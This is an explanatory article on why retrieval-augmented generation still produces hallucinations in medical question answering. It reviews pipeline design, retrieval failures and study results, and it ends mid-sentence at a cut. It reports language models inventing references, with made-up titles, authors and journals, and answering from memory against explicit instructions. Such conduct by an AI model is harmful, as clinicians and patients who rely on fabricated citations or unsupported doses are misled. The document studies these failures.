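# Why retrieval-augmented generation still hallucinates in medicine

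## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as a hallucination?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which then writes the answer. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training. RAG adds text to its input, such as a clinical guideline or a drug label. Medical developers use RAG largely to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the available sources do not support.

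Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has not eliminated hallucinations in medicine. RAG systems still recommend drugs and herbal formulas that do not exist, list the wrong doses or ingredients for real ones, and attribute evidence about one drug to another. The basic design of RAG explains much of this.

### Where the method came from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This parametric memory is hard to inspect or revise. To address this, Lewis and colleagues added a second store that people can read and edit, a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million 100-word pieces, and a component that searches it.

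The combination did better than the language model alone. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions written with and without retrieval, and found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version in 7.1%. The second store was also easy to update, because the researchers could swap the files without retraining anything. They asked the system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named the right person about 70% of the time with the Wikipedia edition from the matching year, and 12% of the time or less with the wrong year's edition. Lewis and colleagues suggested that such a system might be given "a medical index".

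Medicine had good reasons to adopt the idea. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) point out that the European Society of Cardiology updates its guidelines every few years, so a model has often learned an old version. Similarly, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, cite an evaluation in which six leading models did consistently badly on questions about newly approved drugs. They add that clinicians, who are accountable for their decisions, need evidence they can check as well as a recommendation.

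By May 2025 there was a sizeable literature. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found 67 studies that met its criteria. Of these, 36 searched plain text and 17 used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked pairs such as "formula contains herb". A later systematic review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, found that researchers had studied RAG more than any other remedy for hallucination in healthcare AI.

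### The pipeline in order

Kumar, Nandakumar and colleagues (2026) describe a typical medical set-up in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*. They wanted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate how badly a narrowing in the heart's arteries obstructs blood flow, based on X-ray images of the arteries. The retrieved text was meant to supply thresholds and guideline context.

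The first step is to split the source text into passages, which technical papers call chunks. Kumar and colleagues combined three American cardiology guidelines and a scientific statement into one file, and software split the text into passages of 500 characters. Each passage shared 100 characters with the next, so a sentence at the boundary had some chance of appearing whole in one of them. Other designers keep an entire recommendation table as one passage, which has its own drawbacks.

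Next, a separate model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts have similar lists. In this case each list had 1,536 numbers. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a list too, and the system compares the question with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding d,

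cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If d is (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Many systems, including those of Kumar and colleagues and Masimov and colleagues, first scale every list to length 1, so the top line alone gives the cosine.

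Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, but not whether one answers the other.

The system then gives the model only the k highest-scoring passages, called the top k. Both of these cardiology studies set k at 5, while Kim, Sohn and colleagues used 16. Kumar and colleagues describe their choice as a compromise between providing enough context and including irrelevant material, but they did not test other values.

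This kind of ranking is called flat retrieval. The system searches all passages as a single list by similarity to the question, ignoring chapters, tables and relations between facts. In the joined file, a passage from the guideline on chronic coronary disease is ranked against one from the guideline on acute coronary syndromes, even if the patient clearly has only one of the two conditions. Designers can restore some of the structure. For example, Masimov and colleagues compared an unfiltered search with searches confined to the relevant guideline or section.

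Finally, the system pastes the selected passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The template in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) contains only a one-line instruction to answer based on the context, followed by the passages, the question and the word "Answer". It does not include the similarity scores.

In the original system they did not. Lewis and colleagues had the model work out a probability for an answer y to a question x with each passage z separately, and then weighted the results by how well each passage had matched:

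p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages

A weak match therefore counted for less. With a pasted prompt, the fifth-best passage arrives looking just like the best one.

### A made-up example

Suppose a doctor asks, "What dose of drug A should a patient with severe kidney failure receive?" The drug, the passages and the scores below are invented, and k is 2.

| Rank | Passage | Cosine | In the prompt? |
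|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kidneys clear drug A, and kidney failure raises its level in the blood. | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | The usual adult dose of drug A is 500 mg twice a day. | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | If creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, give 250 mg once a day. | 0.74 | No |

The doctor needs the third passage. Creatinine clearance measures kidney function, and a value below 30 means severe impairment. But the passage contains neither the term "kidney failure" nor the drug's name, which was in a heading that the cutting step left in another passage. The third passage therefore gets the lowest score and is left out.

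The model now has two true, relevant passages. It could easily write "500 mg twice a day, with close monitoring", which is four times the correct daily amount. It could also halve the usual dose on general principles and write "250 mg twice a day", which is still double the correct amount. Either answer would read well, and the doctor could trace part of it to a real document.

Nothing in the prompt shows that a third passage exists. A top-k search returns k passages whatever the collection holds; if it held nothing about drug A, the system would send the two nearest passages about something else. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls context sufficient when it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The two passages in the example are relevant but insufficient, and the basic pipeline doesn't test whether passages are sufficient.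 A designer can extend the pipeline by adding such a test, setting a minimum score, or instructing the model to decline when the evidence is missing. For 31% of the medical questions that Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested, none of the top 16 passages was relevant.

### What the model adds from memory

The model can continue beyond what the passages say because retrieval influences its answer without restricting it. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passages and what it has written so far. The passages shift those probabilities, often a great deal, but do not set any of them to zero. The model can still produce a drug name or a dose that appears in no passage, and it computes the probabilities with the same parameters that hold its parametric memory.

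This was visible from the start and at first looked like a strength. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its documents would have scored zero. The effect is much bigger in larger models. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient, but often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer.

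In medical tests, models also mix retrieved text with internal knowledge. Kim, Sohn and colleagues asked two models to list references for their RAG answers, then checked the references against the retrieved passages. The model itself, rather than the search, had supplied 10.2% of the references for GPT-4o and 37.8% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, the relevance of the retrieved text had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (r = 0.07). *HEAD-QA v2* interprets this as a sign that the models relied mainly on internal knowledge. However, it tested small, older models, and the correlation would also be near zero if the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

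Models sometimes answer from memory even when told to use only the retrieved passages. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) took general-knowledge questions, replaced the true answer in the supporting text with a false one, and instructed models to answer strictly from that text. GPT-4o-mini was counted as falling back on the original answer in 47.1% of these conflicts, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 34.9%. An answer counted if the model gave it an average probability above 5% per token, and replies were limited to five tokens, so the figures are better evidence of a pull towards memory than of what a user would have read. The remembered answers in this test were correct, but when a guideline revision changes a dose, the same pull favours the old dose over the correct one in the text.

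### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Machine translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the input sentence. In research on summarization, it came to mean anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With general-purpose chatbots, it increasingly came to mean factual error.

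The difference between these senses matters for RAG. Suppose the model in the kidney example writes "250 mg once a day" from memory. The statement is true, but it is supported only by a third passage in the collection, not by either passage in the prompt. Whether it counts as a hallucination therefore depends on whether the judge checks only the prompt or the whole collection. Or suppose the collection holds last decade's guideline and the model copies it perfectly. The dose then has a source but may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should state what it takes as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Sources do disagree in practice. Masimov and colleagues manually reviewed 606 claims that an automatic checker had flagged as contradicting a guideline. They classed 50 as deviations between sources and 37 as mismatches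 between guideline versions, and counted none of those 87 as true hallucinations.

Some medical definitions of hallucination are very broad. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes any misleading medical content that a model generates. The narrower test, whether a claim is false or unsupported by the available sources, is easier to apply and covers four kinds of error that recur in medical RAG. The first and last examples below come from that paper, and the other two are made up.

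| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented name | The answer recommends "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. |
| Real name with invented details | The answer gives a real herbal formula an ingredient that no edition of its recipe contains. |
| Misattribution | A trial found that drug A prevents strokes, and the answer credits drug B with the result. |
| Contradiction of the source | The notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and the answer prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. |

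An invented prescription is an answer that recommends a drug or formula that does not exist, or gives a real one a made-up composition, dose or use. In traditional Chinese medicine, a formula is a named combination of herbs, often with set doses, recorded in a classical text or pharmacopoeia. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses "misattribution" for any content credited to the wrong source or person. Medical misattribution is more specific and more dangerous because it applies real evidence to the wrong drug, disease or patient.

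Some of the four kinds are harder to catch than others. Software can catch an invented drug name by checking it against a register of licensed drugs. A trial result attributed to the wrong drug passes that check because both drugs and the trial exist. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect 11 types of hallucination in general text, where GPT-4o had planted most of the hallucinations. The model correctly classified text as hallucinated or sound 89.1% of the time. For the type that includes confusing one individual or event with another, its F1 score (which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms) was only 26.87, and it often labelled such errors as no hallucination.

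## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate overall?

Retrieval makes medical answers modestly more accurate on average. Results in individual studies range from large gains to losses, depending mostly on whether the collection contains the answer and how well the model could already answer without retrieval.

The average comes from a meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025), who pooled studies that compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. They found an odds ratio of 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A model that gets 60% of questions right has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 2.025, and the new accuracy is

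2.025 / (1 + 2.025) = 0.669

Retrieval would therefore raise accuracy from 60% to about 67%, leaving about 33 in every 100 answers wrong. The confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 64% to 70%.

An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise accuracy from 60% to 67%, but a better model would gain less, going from 80% to 84% or from 90% to 92%. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, describe the result as an improvement "by a factor of 1.35", which would turn 60% into 81% if it applied to accuracy rather than to the odds. They also note that the effect varied considerably between clinical domains.

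### Where retrieval helped most

One of the clearest positive results comes from radiology. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on 100 invented requests for advice about iodinated contrast media. Radiologists inject these to make vessels and organs stand out on CT scans. A radiologist who did not know which system had written each answer found hallucinations in eight answers without retrieval and in none with it. In one case, the model alone recommended a total dose of 5–10 mL for a 15 kg child. With retrieval, it calculated 22.5–30 mL from the child's weight.

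The collection suited the task unusually well. It held only 66 short passages in question-and-answer form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted them from sources that included contrast guidelines and hospital protocols, and two radiologists corrected them. The system retrieved four passages per question, so the model received about 6% of the collection each time. Language models also drafted the test cases, which radiologists revised to fit the guidelines. A real request, with missing details and a less tidy question, would probably be harder to match to the right passage.

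A hundred cases are also too few to show that the true rate is zero. A system that hallucinated in 3% of its answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no hallucinations in 100. More importantly, the radiologist found no hallucinations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. These models run on their developers' servers and did not use retrieval here. Retrieval therefore removed a weakness in Llama that the stronger models did not show on these questions. That improvement matters most to a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company and so cannot use these models.

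Other small models have gained even more. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tested three small models on 59 questions about American preventive-care guidelines. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 69% for gemma-2-9b, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama reached only 54% when given the entire guideline document in its prompt instead. Larger models can benefit too. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite a neurology test in which GPT-4 went from 60% to 87% when it could draw on a set of documents.

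### The 40% reduction in public health

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *MEGA-RAG* that their system reduced hallucination rates by more than 40%. They compared Llama 3 70B alone, with ordinary RAG, and with their own more elaborate version on 890 yes-or-no questions about public health.

| System | Accuracy | Wrong "yes" answers | Wrong "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.7% | 224 | 72 |
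| Ordinary RAG | 62.8% | 121 | 210 |
| MEGA-RAG | 79.1% | 114 | 71 |

Ordinary RAG did worse than no retrieval. It nearly halved the wrong "yes" answers but almost tripled the wrong "no" answers. The test's design may explain part of this. The researchers excluded passages containing the answers, so that the systems couldn't just look them up, but kept passages on related topics. A model given several related passages, none of which confirms a "yes", may well answer "no".

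MEGA-RAG's 12-point gain over the model alone is good evidence for the whole system, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from retrieval. The system searches using embeddings, keywords and a knowledge graph, then has the model write several candidate answers. It compares these with each other and with the evidence, and searches again if they disagree. Taking a vote among several answers can improve accuracy even without retrieval, and Xu and colleagues did not test that separately.

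The paper does not report a hallucination count to support the 40% figure. It directly compares hallucinations on only one question, whether drinking silver-ion water prevents viral infections. The figure may refer to wrong answers, since MEGA-RAG gave 44% fewer than ordinary RAG (185 versus 331) and 38% fewer than the model alone. But a wrong "yes" is not the same as an invented fact. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the paper as showing a drop of more than 40% in hallucinations relative to a model without retrieval.

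### Where retrieval did not help

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues found that retrieval did not make models more accurate about when to give antibiotics before dental work, a decision dentists face regularly. Dental work can release bacteria into the blood, and in some patients these infect the heart (infective endocarditis), so dentists give high-risk patients antibiotics beforehand. The researchers wrote 28 true-or-false questions based on the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline, let the models search that guideline, and ran the test five times.

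GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with retrieval (62.9% and 69.3%) than without it. When the prompt began by describing the model as an experienced dentist, retrieval slightly raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini and slightly lowered Claude's.

This is weak evidence that retrieval does harm. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each question counted for 3.6 percentage points. The scores without retrieval came from the team's earlier study, and the companies may have updated the models in between. The test also had little power to detect a difference. If the researchers compared the five runs in pairs, as the design suggests, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test could not have produced a p-value below 0.0625, so even a drop in all five runs would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

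The researchers marked an answer wrong if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer, so a model would have lost a mark for correctly saying that its retrieved passages did not settle the question. This may help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, when guessing would earn about 50%.

In a small pilot, the researchers also gave DeepSeek Reasoner, their most accurate system without the dentist prompt, to ten trainees. With its help, the average score of five final-year dental students fell from 82.9% to 79.3%, and that of five postgraduates rose from 85.0% to 86.4%. Both groups took about 70% longer. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out in a published reply, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, that nobody tested how the trainees would do with the guideline itself. They also object to judging such systems by overall accuracy.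 Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is much more dangerous than giving them to someone who doesn't need them, but each counts as one wrong answer.

Two other findings are better evidence against a general benefit. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding text from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. In a study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 18 medical experts judged models' answers and found that ordinary RAG often made the answers worse.

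### Does the collection hold the answer?

Much of the disagreement disappears when questions are separated by type. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 13 datasets with 14,816 test items in English and Chinese. The table gives percentage accuracy on the five English multiple-choice datasets, without and then with retrieval. With retrieval, the models received eight passages per question from a collection drawn from Wikipedia and PubMed, the main database of biomedical research abstracts.

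| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 93.1 → 92.5 | 78.9 → 78.2 | 61.6 → 61.4 |
| MedQA (exams) | 86.5 → 89.3 | 61.5 → 67.3 | 54.1 → 53.6 |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 76.2 → 75.8 | 56.2 → 57.8 | 44.5 → 45.2 |
| BioASQ (research) | 88.1 → 90.5 | 76.9 → 86.4 | 61.6 → 70.2 |
| PubMedQA (research) | 57.2 → 78.3 | 36.7 → 68.7 | 32.6 → 63.5 |

GPT-4o gained five points on average, but more than four-fifths of that came from PubMedQA. The average gain on the other four sets was about one point. PubMedQA asks about the findings of particular research abstracts, and the search can often find the abstract a question is based on. Exam questions mostly test general medical knowledge and reasoning about a case. A strong model can answer these from memory, and a research abstract may not address them.

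The choice of collection also had a large effect. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% with medical sources, 60.2% with web search and 57.4% with general sources. Combining the medical and general sources gave 68.7%, so adding the general sources did not lower accuracy in this case.

Deka and Singh (2026) tested the same idea on 1,752 health claims in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The scores below are F1 averaged over the three verdicts, for language models that gave only a verdict.

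| What the model saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 33.1 |
| The claim and retrieved PubMed abstracts | 34.3 |
| The claim and the reference evidence | 64.8 |

The models could use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it. When Deka and Singh knew which abstract a claim came from, the top ten search results included that abstract only 22% of the time. The average again combines opposite effects. On claims from PubMedQA, retrieval raised the score from 11.8 to 50.2, but it lowered the score from 25.7 to 22.4 on PUBHEALTH, a set of public-health claims that made up more than half the test. Checking a public-health claim may require a news report or official guidance, but PubMed instead offers an authoritative abstract on a related subject.

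Narrow collections make the search much easier. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) searched a single patient-education website about heart failure. With their best method, the top seven documents included 93% of the relevant ones on average. The comparison with PubMed somewhat favors the website, because a language model had generated the questions from its pages. The study also didn't test answers without retrieval, so it doesn't show how much retrieval improved them.

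### How much did the model already know?

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from retrieving a well-known guideline because it was probably in their training data. The results of Wada and colleagues fit this explanation, as do those from the MRAG benchmark, where GPT-3.5 gained almost twice as much as GPT-4o on average.

But weak models do not always gain much from retrieval. PMC-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters and the lowest average score in the benchmark, gained only 4.1 points, and its accuracy on MedQA fell from 44.3% to 42.6% with retrieval. Li and Zhu conclude that larger models tend to benefit more because smaller ones are worse at following instructions and using the retrieved passages. The largest gains seem to go to models that lack the relevant facts but read well enough to use them. That would also explain the big improvements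 in Sivakumar and colleagues' small but fairly recent models.

### What did the researchers count?

Most of these experiments measured whether the model chose the right option, which is only an indirect measure of hallucination. A model can choose the correct antibiotic and then invent a dose in its explanation, or choose the wrong one without inventing anything. Wada and colleagues did count hallucinations, but they included missing contraindications, where the model failed to warn that a patient should not have the treatment. Under a narrower definition, these would be omissions.

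Even for a single system, retrieval can improve results on one measure and worsen them on another. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024), healthcare professionals judged answers to 100 consumer questions about eye conditions. Retrieval from about 70,000 documents raised the average score for attributing claims to evidence from 1.86 to 2.48 but lowered the score for accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23. Both differences were statistically significant.

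Results can also depend on whether a language model or a human expert judges the answers. In the radiology study, three language models used as judges all ranked Llama with retrieval above GPT-4o mini, while the radiologist preferred GPT-4o mini. Wada and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to speed, which the automatic judges scored and the radiologist ignored.

These inconsistencies make summary figures hard to trust. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that RAG reduced hallucinations by 30–50%, but only 18 of the 44 studies it reviewed examined RAG. The reviewers did not calculate a pooled estimate because the studies' designs and measures differed too much, and they rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. They also say the ophthalmology system improved accuracy, but its own evaluation found the opposite.

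*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 healthcare studies found in searches up to May 2026. The studies were inconsistent in how they defined what they claimed to measure. Only 30% evaluated the search separately from the final answer, and 29% included formal safety testing. Some 26% checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer, and 14% did so in fine detail. Of the 94 studies that used human judges, 26 reported how much the judges agreed. Of all the studies, 89% took place entirely offline, away from clinical work.

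### Do the results still hold for newer models?

Nearly all of the numbers above come from models that their developers have since replaced. Wada and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Sivakumar and colleagues used versions of Llama 3. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues described GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as legacy models when they tested them in spring 2025. The MRAG paper appeared in 2026 but relies on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. Its exact gains may not carry over to newer models, especially on exams, where those models have less room to improve.

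Deka and Singh found that poorly matched evidence was still a problem with more recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Retrieval lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score under three of the four prompts they tried and raised it only from 41.7 to 42.1 under the fourth.

Even a stronger model lacks information that was not in its training data. In the radiology study, the improvements were concentrated in cases that depended on the hospital's own protocols or on recently updated guidelines. Any model needs the relevant document to answer such questions, so retrieval helps if the search finds the right page.

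## What happens when the search misses the relevant passages?

When the search misses, the model usually answers anyway. A strong model falls back on what it learned in training and gets most of its facts right, though it tends to leave more out. A weaker model makes more false statements and cites more sources that do not exist.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, Sohn and colleagues, who graded each stage of the pipeline separately. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 cases modelled on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered all 200 questions with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages per question from a collection that combined PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians.

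Each question came with an expert-written answer, and together these answers contained 1,925 essential statements. Human annotators had already marked the statements in the answers to patients, and GPT-4o extracted them from the answers to the exam cases. Eighteen medical experts, ranging from medical students to clinical fellows, then made 80,502 judgments about the passages, the references and the answers. In 30,800 of these, they decided whether a passage supported an essential statement.

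### How much did the search find?

Kim, Sohn and colleagues called a passage relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one essential statement. They used three measures of the top k passages:

- precision@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k
- miss@k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k ÷ all questions
- coverage@k = essential statements that at least one top-k passage supports ÷ all essential statements

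Suppose an answer needs three statements and the search returns four passages. One passage supports two of the statements, and the other three passages support none. Precision@4 is 25% (1/4) and coverage@4 is 67% (2/3). The question does not count as a miss, even though the model still has no passage supporting the third statement.

The table gives the results for k = 16.

| Measure | All questions | Patients' questions | Exam-style cases |
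|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| Miss@16 | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Coverage@16 | 33% | 40% | 26% |

The passages therefore lacked two-thirds of what a complete answer needed. The search did worse on the exam-style cases by every measure. Retrieving fewer passages would have made misses more common, because the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and 82% of exam-style cases.

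### From 16 passages to a list of references

The average question had about 3.5 relevant passages among the 16 retrieved (0.217 × 16). The models' reference lists show how many of these they cited and how many sources they added themselves.

| Per question, on average | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages available | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Relevant passages cited | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited | 2.6 | 1.6 |
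| References the model supplied itself | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The models were somewhat better than chance at picking relevant passages. Of the passages they cited, 41% were relevant for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, compared with about 22% if they had chosen at random. But both still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, and GPT-4o used only about half of the relevant passages it had.

The search found no relevant passages for 31% of questions, so these averages imply about five for each of the others. For the questions with none, even perfect sorting would have left the model with nothing relevant to cite.

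The prompt allowed the models to add outside references of their own, but when the researchers looked for these online, they could not verify 13.3% of GPT-4o's or 77.2% of Llama's. Many of Llama's had made-up titles, authors or journals. Llama added so many outside references that the unverifiable ones made up about 29% of all its references, or more than one per answer. For GPT-4o, the share was about 1%. A reader would see real and invented references in the same numbered list, with the same formatting.

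### Did the answers get worse?

Retrieval made the answers slightly less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

The error rate per statement is very different from the error rate per answer because the answers averaged about 20 statements each. If every statement had an independent 2% chance of being false, only 67% of answers (0.98²⁰) would be free of errors. A small rise in the error rate per statement can therefore put errors in many more answers.

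These results are better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200. Each model wrote only one answer per question in each condition, with some randomness in its wording. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

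Other recent studies have also found that retrieval has small effects. It "barely moves" answer quality in *MAM-AI* (2026), a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found small, inconsistent gains in five open-weight models. However, retrieval can still help when the search is unreliable. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), most search models put the right document first less than half the time on questions about rare cases, yet retrieval improved the answers overall.

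Kim, Sohn and colleagues grouped the models' statements by the source they cited to see how much the quality of the evidence mattered. The table shows the percentage of statements in each group that were true.

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A reference the model supplied | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o stayed about 95% factual even when it cited irrelevant passages, so bad retrieval does not always produce a false answer. The model had probably learned most of these facts in training. But a doctor who follows an irrelevant citation will not find support for the statement, even if it is true.

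Llama's accuracy depended much more on the evidence. Its statements were false 6.2% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 14.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. Some of this gap may come from the statements themselves, since well-known facts may be easier both to find and to get right.

The completeness results avoid that problem because they measure answers with and without retrieval against the same essential statements. The table shows how often the answers included those statements.

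| The supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the right passage and the model used it. When the search missed, both models left out facts that they had included when answering without passages. The search missed for about two-thirds of all essential statements, and Llama lost 6.5 points on them. The irrelevant passages seem to have caused these omissions. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

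Some of the errors were obvious. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned passages about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but the length of the flu season with it.

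Other errors were more plausible. When asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as a standard dose. In another case, it first correctly classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal, but changed its answer after receiving a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL in a different context.

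### Why do medical searches miss?

The search can miss relevant passages when the case description is long. A case may include the patient's age, history, medicines, vital signs and test results, of which only one or two point to the answer. The embedding has to represent all of this in a single list of numbers, so the nearest passages may match the incidental details. Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that very short questions give the search too little clinical context.

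In *Med-R³* (2025), two physicians reviewed the failures of another medical AI system and attributed 42% of them to retrieval. Off-topic documents accounted for 28%, sometimes because the question described the symptoms ambiguously.

Even a clear description of a case may share few words with the page that would help. The description might mention a tremor and a shuffling walk, while the page discusses drugs for Parkinson's disease and never mentions how patients walk. Matching them would require inferring the diagnosis from the symptoms.

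*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 search systems on 876 queries of this kind. It scored them from 0 to 100 using nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The best system scored 31.4, compared with 63.2 on a standard general benchmark. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned through the query first, the score rose to 41.4.

MedCPT, the search model in the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, averaged 9.0, while BM25, an older method that matches keywords, scored 15.1. The researchers chose MedCPT because it was the most common choice in the 29 medical RAG studies they reviewed. Their 22% precision therefore fairly represents common practice, but a designer could start with a better search method.

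Better search models have not solved the problem, though. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, searched 30.3 million medical passages for evidence about individual claims. They had a language model check five things about each passage:

- whether it was about the right subject
- whether it applied to the right patients and condition
- whether its content was trustworthy
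- whether it directly confirmed or contradicted the claim
- whether the cutting step had damaged it

Only 2% of MedCPT's passages passed all five checks, compared with 14.5% for the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Passing all five is much harder than partly supporting one essential statement, so these percentages are not comparable with the 22%. Most of the newer model's remaining failures were passages that covered the wrong patients or condition, or mentioned the topic without settling the claim. Searching the web through Google instead did not help the system catch more errors.

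Huang and colleagues also point out that sources may express the same fact in different terms. For example, a claim might give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams while the source gives it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Someone then has to assume a weight and convert the dose before the passage is useful.

### Conditions that look alike

Different diseases often share symptoms, so a passage about the wrong disease can match a case closely. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method for this problem called contrastive hypothesis retrieval. It imitates differential diagnosis, in which a doctor considers similar conditions and rules them out.

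A language model first writes two short texts. One describes the likely answer (H⁺), and the other describes the most plausible wrong answer (H⁻). The system then scores each passage d by its similarity to both:
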